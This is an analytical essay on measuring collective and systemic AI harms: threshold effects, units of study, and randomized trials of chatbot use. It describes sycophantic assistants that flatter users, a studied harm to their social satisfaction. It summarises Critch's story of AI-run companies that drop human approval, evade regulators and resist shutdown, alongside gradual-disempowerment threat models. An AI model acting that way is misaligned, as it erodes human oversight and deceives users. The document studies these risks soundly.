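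*Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, argues that studying individuals isn't enough, even though, as in the engineer's objection, it is always an individual who drinks the water and falls ill. A study of why one child in a village fell ill and another didn't might lead to advice about boiling water, whereas a study of why one village has more illness than another might lead to a clean water supply.

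Marmot also shows that a major cause can still predict individual cases badly. In a study of British civil servants, 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. But age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer.

In the loneliness example, the engineer is right that each assistant that raises its users' scores does some of the harm. But a test that passes or fails single replies can't detect this harm, because no reply fails. A test of one model could detect it by measuring the model's users instead, although a trial would need a great many people to detect a shift of 0.02 SD. It still makes sense to divide the harm by model. If four assistants each had a quarter of the users, fixing one would prevent about a quarter of the 1.1 million cases.

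The 1.1 million figure rests on the strong assumption that everyone moves by the same amount. The average would also rise by 0.02 SD if 2% of users moved by a full SD and the rest didn't move at all. About 2.7 million more people would then cross the danger line, and some of their conversations might well look bad, so the engineer would be right to look for them. If only contented people far from the line became a little lonelier, almost nobody would cross it. An investigator who has measured only the average can't tell these possibilities apart. Assuming a tiny shift and multiplying it by a billion doesn't show that there is any harm.

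Remedies given to everyone can also do small harms that add up. Rose describes a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. A company that made its assistant urge every user to see friends would need to check that the advice didn't make some of them feel worse.

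### Harms that begin at a threshold

The engineer's first inference, that a bad total implies bad contributions, can fail when harm begins only above a certain total. Suppose the town's four chatbots also help residents write complaints to the council. If more than 1,000 complaints arrive in a month, the council takes its only housing inspector off visits to answer letters, and 50 dangerous flats go uninspected. Each chatbot helps write 300 honest, reasonable complaints a month, which makes 1,200 in total, ignoring any that people write without help.

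If one company redesigns its chatbot so that its users settle their disputes without the council, the total falls to 900 and the inspector goes back to inspecting. Each of the four companies could do this and so prevent all 50 missed inspections on its own. But if each chatbot helps to write 400 complaints, the total is 1,600, and redesigning one still leaves 1,200. The inspector stays at the desk, and each company can truthfully say that its chatbot makes no difference. Adding up what each company could prevent on its own gives 200 missed inspections in the first case and none in the second, although the council misses 50 in both.

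Assigning each company a quarter of the harm, or 12.5 missed inspections, is not a good way to avoid this, because an equal share can differ from what a participant's action changes. Parfit (1984) gives an example in *Reasons and Persons*. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four volunteers are already going, and you can either join them or go elsewhere and save 10 other people by yourself. If you join, your equal share is 20 lives, so counting shares favors joining. But the four would have saved the miners without you, so the only result of your joining is that the 10 others die.

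A regulator with enough money to fix one chatbot could make the same mistake. With 1,600 complaints a month, counting shares would lead it to expect 12.5 more inspections, but there would be none.

In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each used to have one victim, and each turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference to the victim, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

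Parfit thinks that each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and he considers two explanations. One is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, which totals as much as the torturer used to inflict on one person. This works only if pain can get worse without the victim being able to notice. The other is that each torturer belongs to a group that together causes severe pain. Parfit is inclined to believe in unnoticeable harms, but he prefers to rely on the group explanation because it is less controversial.

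The choice affects what an investigator can attribute to one model. If tiny amounts of harm are real, each model causes its own amount, as in the loneliness example, and the investigator can try to measure it. If the wrong is belonging to a group, each company is responsible for taking part but has no individual share of the harm to calculate.

It can also be hard to say who is in the group. Parfit defines it as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. With 1,600 complaints, fixing any two of the four chatbots would be enough, so six different pairs fit the definition. He recognised that cases like this need a further rule, and proposed that someone who believes a group doing good is already large enough has no moral reason to join it.

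He later withdrew the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), which he marked as a very rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought it was enough to ask what each person should do, given what they have reason to believe about everyone else.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) develops this kind of answer with an example about buying chickens. A butcher reorders in crates of 25. If a day's sales come to exactly 25, 50 or any other multiple of 25, one sale fewer would have meant one crate fewer. On any other day, it would have changed nothing. A customer who doesn't know the total therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference to 25 chickens. That averages out to one chicken per purchase, even though most purchases do no harm.

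A company could work out its expected contribution to the missed inspections in the same way. Suppose it knows only that the other chatbots will produce between 501 and 1,500 complaints, with every number equally likely. Its own 300 complaints push the total past 1,000 if the others produce between 701 and 1,000, and the chance of that is 30%. Its expected harm is therefore 30% of 50, or 15 missed inspections. Unlike an equal share, this figure helps predict what would happen if the company changed its product.

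This reasoning holds only while the company is uncertain about the total. Kagan accepts that a customer who knows that other people will buy exactly 66 chickens that day does no harm to chickens by buying the 67th, as long as the purchase doesn't influence anyone else. Likewise, a company that knows the other chatbots will produce 1,200 complaints can expect its own chatbot to do no harm. Kagan's method is useful for deciding whether to release a product, but not for dividing the blame once everyone knows the total.

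Even before anyone knows the total, the chance of making a difference may be much smaller than simple arithmetic suggests. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, uses this point to argue against the appeal to expected consequences. Supply chains have slack, so a shop may throw away a few more chickens instead of changing its order. The council might have slack too, for instance if it can hire temporary staff in a busy month. An investigator has to find out how the institution responds before estimating one chatbot's expected harm.

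Kagan's approach needs some act that tips the balance, and he argues that the torture example must contain one, although none is apparent. A victim with no switches turned will say that he isn't in pain, and with all thousand turned he will say that he is, so at some point one more switch must change his answer. The change could be very slight, such as reporting mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10. (A researcher would need about 15,000 reports at each setting to have a good chance of detecting that difference.) Kagan concludes that every case of this sort has an act that tips the balance.

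Nefsky rejects this in her 2011 reply, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. The victim's answer has to change somewhere, but that doesn't prove the pain feels any different at that point. "In pain" may be a vague description, like "heap", with no single switch that makes it true. If so, no single turn of a switch has even a small chance of making a difference that matters, so no one's turn has any expected harm.

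*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a 2013 blog post, defends Kagan's side. According to the post, such cases are always misdescribed, because either many acts each make a very small difference or a few acts trigger a large one. The expected effect is much the same either way.

I doubt that an investigator of AI harms needs to settle this dispute.

A survey can measure trust on a scale and detect a small fall in the average, even though "People in the town no longer trust their neighbours" is vague and probably no single reply made it true. The philosophers were also asking about one person among thousands, whereas a single chatbot may account for a quarter of the town's conversations. Unless the total is well past a threshold, changing a quarter of all replies at once would usually make a difference, even if removing one might not.

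### Fixing one model at a time

The investigator can test the engineer's objection by asking whether a proportionate share of the harm would have gone away if one model had been fixed from the start and the others had stayed the same. If the models do equal damage per user, that share is the model's share of use. Otherwise, the investigator has to weight use by how often each model causes harm and how severe that harm is.

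The question is worth asking about each model in turn. If one chatbot helped to write 700 of the 1,200 complaints and another helped to write 100, fixing only the first would bring the inspector back, but fixing only the second would not.

The table gives the possible answers for four models that have equal use and do equal damage per user.

| Harm removed by fixing one model | Likely explanation | What to do next |
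|---|---|---|
| About 25%, and some replies are clearly wrong | The harm is a sum of failures | Run larger tests of each model |
| About 25%, but no reply looks wrong | Each model shifts its users slightly | Measure each model's users |
| Nearly all of it | The total is just past a threshold | Measure the total and how close it is to the threshold |
| Some, but well under 25% | Users move to the other models, or the harm levels off as use rises | Find out where users go, and compare harm at different levels of use |
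| Almost none | The total is far past a threshold, or nearly all the affected users move | Study the models together, along with the institution or group they affect |

Users can switch chatbots even when the other models stay the same. Suppose a company with 25% of the town's users makes its chatbot less flattering, and two-fifths of those users leave for rivals that still flatter them. The harm then falls by only 15%. The total is still the sum of the harm from each model, and testing each model could measure it, but the company can't remove its whole share alone. The investigator should therefore estimate the fall in harm twice, once with users staying where they are and once with users free to leave.

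Mistakes shared by several models can also make the total harm greater than the sum of single failures, because a voter who checks a wrong answer with a second assistant may get the same wrong answer.

A proportionate answer doesn't rule out structural risk as Google DeepMind defines it. If four equally popular assistants all gave wrong voting dates, fixing one would leave most of the harm. But the harm would still be a sum of single failures, and larger tests of each model would find those failures.

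The investigator doesn't yet know whether fixing one chatbot would have removed its share of the fall in trust. Trust may have fallen a little with each resident who started using a chatbot, in which case the engineer is right to treat the model, though not the single reply, as the unit of study. But people may also stop calling on their neighbours once enough neighbours have stopped calling on them. Trust would then hold up for a while and drop sharply once enough residents had withdrawn. In that case, fixing one chatbot might have prevented all of the drop or none of it. To tell which happened, the investigator would need to know how trust changed as more residents took up the chatbots, so a survey taken only at the end isn't enough.

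## Choosing a unit of study that contains the cause

Trust in the town may have fallen because residents stopped calling on neighbours who had already stopped calling on them. If so, part of the cause is how residents, including some who have never used a chatbot, responded to each other. An investigator who studies one model or one user will miss this. A national survey would miss the town's decline too, because it would be too small to distinguish from everything else happening in the country.

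The unit of study must be large enough to contain the process that produces the harm, but small enough to have a measurable outcome, a comparison group, and a person or organisation able to act on the result.

### Four tests for a unit

Suppose a joinery firm gets 40 applications for each job. Then applicants start using AI assistants, which write honest, competent letters in a minute, and the firm gets 600. The manager can't read them all, so he hires people his staff recommend. Newcomers to the city, who know nobody at the firm, stop getting interviews.

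An investigator can check whether a unit contains the cause by listing the steps that lead to the harm and seeing which happen inside the unit. Here, assistants make letters easier to write, applicants send more of them, and the manager, who now has too many to read, turns to recommendations. One applicant's conversation with an assistant contains only the first step. A record of everything one newcomer did with three assistants would show 80 good letters and no interviews, but not the reason. The firm together with its applicants contains every step.

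A unit of study that is too small can lead to a wrong answer as well as no answer. If the investigator compares applicants who use assistants with applicants who don't, the users may well get more interviews because they apply to more firms. The assistants would look helpful even if newcomers in both groups were getting fewer interviews than before.

The firm also passes the other tests. The outcome can be measured from its records, which show what share of new employees knew nobody there. Joinery firms that ask applicants to bring in a piece of work can serve as a comparison, because an AI assistant can't make the piece for them. The manager could adopt the same rule, or the job site could limit how many applications each person sends.

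The whole city also contains the cause, but studying it can require a much larger sample. Suppose newcomers make up 5% of the city's workers, and the change lowers their score on a scale of job prospects by 0.4 SD. By the 16/*d*² rule, an investigator who compares newcomers with similar newcomers needs about 100 people in each group. The citywide average falls by only 0.02 SD, and detecting that takes about 40,000 in each group.

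### Five candidate units

An interaction history is the sequence of exchanges between a person and one or more AI systems. A study of the person across all the systems they use also covers what happens to them outside those exchanges, such as whether they can still do their job unaided.

| Unit | Contains the cause when | Outcome to measure | Comparison | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction history | Earlier exchanges change later ones | How replies and messages shift over weeks | Users of another version of the assistant | The company that runs the assistant |
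| Person across all systems | Someone combines systems or switches between them | What the person can do, believes or feels | Similar people who use fewer systems | The person, or a school, employer or doctor |
| Set of models in use | The models share data, components or faults | How often all the models fail the same person | The overlap that chance would produce | Developers, and organisations that buy models |
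| Institution or shared resource | Many people's use of AI strains or starves something they all rely on | Waiting times, error rates, who gets served | Similar institutions with other rules or less AI use | Managers, or whoever sets the rules of access |
| Whole population | Effects reach non-users through work, prices or social life | Wages, survey averages, voter turnout | Other regions, or the same region earlier | Governments |

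A company can easily compare interaction histories by giving two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen users, but its records end when the user closes the window. Researchers who study the person can follow what happens next, though they have to collect the records from several companies or from the person. Researchers who study a set of models can calculate a baseline instead of recruiting a comparison group. If two models each fail 10% of people and the failures are independent, about 1% of people should experience failures from both.

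An institution often does best on the four tests overall, because it usually keeps records, resembles other institutions and has someone in charge. The whole population is the unit most likely to contain the cause, but it is also the least likely to have a good comparison.

### Critch's process that outlasts its participants

Some theorists argue that even an institution is too small a unit of study, because competition would counteract any change it made alone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 forum post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes studying a process instead of the people, companies or AI systems that take part in it.

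A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end whichever participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead without changing the destination. Critch adds that talking the whole group out of the restaurant can be easier than talking one member out of it.

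He applies the idea to AI in a story about a "production web", a network of companies that runs without people:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms use it to build management software, and managers find that they can automate nearly all of their own work.
2. The software spreads through almost every industry. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others feel pressure to automate more.
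3. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, begin trading with one another and soon need nothing from outside the network. One develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
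5. People get plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because antitrust law relies on a standard of consumer welfare. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. People finally agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies' well-defended facilities and can't shut them down.
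7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. A faster version begins with software agents that trade in a new digital currency. By the second year, they are covering the Earth with factories.

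The ending is always the same, and Critch attributes it to competitive pressure to produce, which favours whoever automates next. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that a market's structure and the roles within it explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

Critch's idea gives one reason why fixing a single model may remove almost none of a harm. In the housing inspector example, redesigning one chatbot failed because the other three still helped to write too many complaints. In the production web, removing one company would fail because a rival would take over its role. Investigators can look for such replacement directly. If one law firm goes back to having lawyers read every contract, for instance, they can check whether its clients leave for faster firms and whether the total number of unread contracts stays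 the same.

The matching endings are weak evidence that the process is robust, since Critch wrote all the versions. It is also unclear whether competition or the software caused the outcome. In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training. A sceptic could call this an ordinary failure of single systems, and argue that software faithful to its shareholders would have saved some drinking water for them. The best answer is probably that competition can weaken such faithfulness. A board might tell its software to stop asking for approval because approval takes time, even if it would prefer that all boards slow down. A test of the software might not reveal this problem, because the software would be following instructions.

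Critch still supports work on individual systems. He recommends giving each one strong preferences against marginalising people, and also reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. But he acknowledges that researchers have yet to work out what level is tolerable in a given industry. Until someone can measure the pressure, nobody can check whether people lose control faster in industries that have more of it.

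### Kasirzadeh's loss of resilience

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, examines how many different harms can weaken the same society. It contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a destructive goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

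Kasirzadeh treats the world as a system of economic, political, military and other subsystems. A disturbance starts in one subsystem and spreads to others through the links between them. Feedback amplifies the disturbance, and once it passes a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

Her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it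 harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

On this hypothesis, a society with sound institutions might have recovered from the same attack. Counting incidents would therefore be a poor way to measure the risk, because the number could stay level while each incident took longer to put right. It would be better to measure how well a system recovers.

The philosopher Vredenburgh, who applies the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses banks to illustrate the problem. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another, the shortages didn't cause failures that would have prompted stricter rules. The system looked sound until it was close to collapse. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate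 how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop comparable tests for social systems.

A hospital could switch off its AI scheduling system for one day each year and record how many appointments the staff manage to keep. This test would measure fragility in a single hospital, which can be compared with other hospitals and has a manager who can respond to the result.

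One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't rule out that some people could rebuild afterwards.

The other objection is that the model is too complex for anyone to track or predict its effects. Kasirzadeh calls the complexity an advantage because it gives researchers a reason to monitor thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability. But she says that how to identify such signs is an open question, and she leaves setting thresholds to other work. Her reply is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't yet make the hypothesis testable.

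Vredenburgh used the distinction to criticise Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had set out several ways humanity might survive AI. In one of them, a "technical plateau", AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh objected that a plateau wouldn't stop weaker systems from making institutions fragile. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they had included long time horizons for this reason, so a period in which weak systems caused extinction over hundreds of years wouldn't count as a plateau. This protects their classification, but nobody alive during a supposed plateau could then distinguish it from the early part of a slow collapse.

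The two sides also disagree about the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that whether the principle rules out a policy depends on how many decisions are considered together. A regulator assessing one AI system may see large benefits and a tiny risk, but the risk may look serious once the regulator considers every approval together. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is a political difficulty, but reply that each year of development makes AI harder to remove, so even a decision about one year should take into account the later harm it makes more likely.

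### Kulveit and colleagues on the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It says these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without people. The paper considers the second reason more important, and it is the one that AI could remove.

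In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gives them influence over what companies produce.

Ideas have depended on people too. An ideology that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human believers. States have also needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

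The three systems can also weaken one another. Voters might want the state to protect wages, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people may live well while losing influence over an economy that increasingly serves AI operations. In the absolute form, they can no longer afford necessities such as food and energy because AI systems outbid them for land and electricity.

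This makes it difficult to choose an outcome to measure. GDP could grow quickly during relative disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so either rising or falling wages today would fit the theory.

Labour's share of GDP is more informative, since they expect it to fall gradually towards zero. If AI took over a large and growing part of office work for ten years while that share stayed near 60%, this would seriously weaken the economic part of their argument. A fall would support them less than it might seem, because monopolies or tax changes could also cause it.

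A comparison case is even harder to find. Kulveit and colleagues say that people struggle to recognise how much these systems depend on human work because "we have never seen its absence". Countries funded by oil revenue instead of taxes might be a partial substitute, but they differ from other countries in many ways, and political scientists still dispute how oil affects their governments.

It is also unclear who could act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the economic route, from widespread AI use through job losses to people who can't meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, by guiding how society adopts AI and by meeting people's needs. That work would fall largely to governments, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have less reason to do it.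 They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, offer smaller units, which they arrange by what a model is connected to:

- At the single-model level, many organisations rely on one model. If it is biased, the same bias can affect hiring, lending and content moderation.
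- At the multi-model level, separate models fail together because developers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. Financial firms that use such models may all sell during the same crisis.
- At the level of a model and a platform, the model and its users reinforce each other's behaviour. A social media feed that maximises engagement can create echo chambers in this way.
- At the level of a model and an institution, an organisation such as a police force builds a model into its decisions. If old arrest records are biased, predictive policing can send officers back to the same districts and entrench the bias.

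Hacker and colleagues judge whether a risk is systemic by asking how large it is, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it can spread unpredictably through connected systems. They object that the EU's AI Act ties systemic risk mainly to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model below that threshold could still do widespread damage if hospitals or power companies depend on it. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes its duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach is a better guide than computing power to how far a failure could spread, though it doesn't show whether people could switch to an alternative.

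The levels are more practical units than "the economy" because an investigator can usually name the organisations involved. But none of the levels is an individual person, so the scheme has no obvious place for someone who is harmed by moving between three assistants, each with different faults and a different owner.

### Objections to large units

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that worsens the harm. He argues that they treat people as "relatively static onlookers", although disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have already demanded protection from AI through their union.

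The charge of passivity is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that economic power would help companies defeat such efforts. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots. But in both accounts resistance fails or adds to the damage, and neither account shows that this outcome is inevitable.

There is some historical evidence for both sides. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to a different critic, say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

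Even a temporary delay is useful, because a region that adopts AI five years late can serve as a comparison. Jedlička also expects the European Union, the United States and China to follow different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global outcome. If he is right, researchers will have more to compare, but they can't isolate the effect of AI from three large economies that differ in many other ways. Even with ten countries in each group, the rule of 16/*d*² implies that a study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 SD or more between national averages, however many people it surveyed in each country.

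Second, people can fit almost any bad news into a broad enough theory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists five kinds of accumulative risk, including mass unemployment, concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge. Suppose someone follows five such trends, and each has an even chance of getting worse for reasons unrelated to AI. If the trends are independent, the chance that at least one gets worse is 31 in 32, or about 97%. Anyone who chooses the trend afterwards will nearly always find one that seems to support the theory.

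Investigators can reduce this problem by stating in advance which trend should change, where it should change first and what result would count against the theory. Jedlička's alternative also needs predictions stated in advance. He thinks social reactions may make AI's path branch, reverse or jump, and it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict this.

A large theory can still be useful if it makes predictions about smaller units. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. Researchers can test this within one industry by comparing the market shares of insurers that require a person to approve each claim with those of insurers that no longer do. If the cautious insurers kept their market share for years, the theory would lose one of its main mechanisms. If they lost customers, that mechanism would be more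 credible, but researchers would still need separate evidence that culture and the state would follow.

### One harm for each unit

- **Interaction history.** Over four months, an assistant praises each draft of a woman's novel a little more than the last, until she stops cutting anything. Each compliment is reasonable, and the escalation shows only when someone reads the replies in order.
- **Person across all systems.** A man asks four chatbots whether he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. Three tell him to see his doctor. The fourth accurately lists reasons why some patients stop, and he acts on the list. Each company has a record of one acceptable conversation.
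- **Set of models in use.** Five letting agencies screen tenants with models from five developers. All five models reject a woman because she has a gap in her address history from the months she spent in a refuge. Each model makes few mistakes overall, but she can't rent a flat anywhere.
- **Institution or shared resource.** Farmers stop posting questions on a repair forum because assistants answer them well. Three years later, the forum has nothing about newer tractors, so neither the farmers nor the assistants can look up the answers. Forums on subjects that assistants handle badly would provide a comparison.
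- **Whole population.** Residents of the town withdraw from their neighbours, and neighbours who have never used a chatbot withdraw in turn. The investigator has to survey users and non-users alike, and compare the town with similar towns where people took up chatbots later.

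## Following people over months of use

A resident of the town has told a chatbot about her neighbour's barking dog forty times since January. She used to knock on his door when the noise got bad, but she has stopped. Surveys in January and December would record the change, but nobody can observe how she would have behaved without the chatbot. Researchers have to estimate that from similar people, preferably by randomly assigning people to systems.

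Researchers could tell from her chat history whether the chatbot takes her side more readily each month, but they would have to ask her whether she still knocks.

### Why longer transcripts are not enough

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for studying people this way in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*. They use "interaction harms" to mean gradual changes in behaviour, beliefs or relationships over repeated use. A tester who reads a reply can tell that it contains manipulative language, but not whether it influenced anyone's decision. Standard test prompts also come mostly from researchers and paid online workers. They therefore represent one "universal" user, even though models adapt their replies to the person they appear to be talking to.

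The paper recommends drawing a causal trace before collecting any data. For the woman with the noisy neighbour, the trace might start with the developer training the chatbot on users' approval. As a result, the chatbot tends to agree with her, so she feels vindicated, so she stops knocking. Researchers can test each step separately. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues add that once experiments on people have confirmed a link between a model's behaviour and a harm, testers can go back to checking models for that behaviour, which is much cheaper. Part of the reason to follow people is therefore to improve tests of single models.

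Li and colleagues call this problem trajectory neglect, which they define as "the underestimation of harms that depend on histories of AI use or deployment". They think it happens when safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They object in particular to concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. A longer transcript doesn't solve this if the grader labels only the final answer. Counting small failures doesn't solve it either, because the order matters. A request for personal details may be more persuasive after the user has come to trust the system, and a later reply can undo the damage of an earlier one.

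Their objection to that inference is sound, but only measurements could show that people underestimate the harms.

### Designing the study

Researchers need to choose the adverse outcome before they see the data. In the town, they might count how many residents try to talk to the other person within a week of a dispute, leaving out disputes with bad landlords. Li and colleagues warn that a change in users isn't necessarily a harm, which matters here because scores on the same scale can improve or worsen. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with students at several institutions, those who used a well-being programme became slightly less lonely over time than the other students and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging.

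A baseline survey shows where each person started. It also saves money, because adjusting for the baseline roughly halves the number of participants a trial needs if people's scores at the beginning and end correlate at 0.7.

Next, the researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the chatbot. The versions can differ in response style, memory of earlier conversations, or how far they adapt to the user, which is the subject of the longitudinal study *Tailored to you* (2026). Random assignment evens out differences in personality and circumstances across large groups.

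Measuring repeatedly can reveal effects that come and go. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people on days 7 and 14, but not on days 1 or 21. Researchers who surveyed them only at the end would have missed this. But each extra survey is also another opportunity for a chance result, so the researchers should say in advance which date matters most. (They found no significant effect on loneliness or social health at any point.)

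Finally, a survey some weeks after use ends helps to distinguish a passing mood from a lasting change.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

A sycophantic assistant affirms whatever the user thinks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such an assistant in a trial of 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement might do harm.

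All three assistants ran on the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. Because models tend to be sycophantic by default, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies.

The researchers preregistered four primary outcomes, and only one differed significantly between the two groups. It was the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the assistant. On a 7-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The other three outcomes were how well people felt other humans understood them, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above average.

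The result in the paper's title concerns an outcome the researchers registered as exploratory. People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They didn't spend less time with others. Lower satisfaction was statistically associated with a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by the assistant and by other people. This fits the researchers' explanation that easy understanding from a machine raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

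Randomization makes this good evidence that sycophancy itself had an effect. But the comparison is with a neutral assistant. The group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys, so there is no weekly record of how satisfied people were without one. The neutral assistant might have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged.

A further experiment with 1,099 people is also relevant to the woman and the dog. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether one conversation with the sycophantic assistant made people in a conflict blame the other person more or consider that person's view less, and found neither effect. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation of the town's decline, though it can't rule out an effect after forty conversations.

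People may also choose the assistant that leaves them less satisfied. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. A company that relied on users' choices to correct the problem would probably make it worse.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They tested nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

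In the updated version of the paper, the researchers report no significant effect of any assigned condition on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to.

The second finding doesn't establish that longer use made people lonelier, because the researchers assigned the voices and topics at random but let participants decide how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Suppose a man's marriage ends in the second week. He is lonelier and has evenings to fill, so he talks to the chatbot for an hour instead of five minutes. His use and his loneliness rise together even if the chatbot has no effect on him or helps a little. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day doesn't solve this, because his marriage ended later.

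The lack of significant effects is also limited as evidence. With about 327 people for each way of talking, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so if all nine versions increased loneliness equally, the trial would show no difference between them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, acknowledges that there was no group without AI and adds that 28 days may be too short for measurable change.

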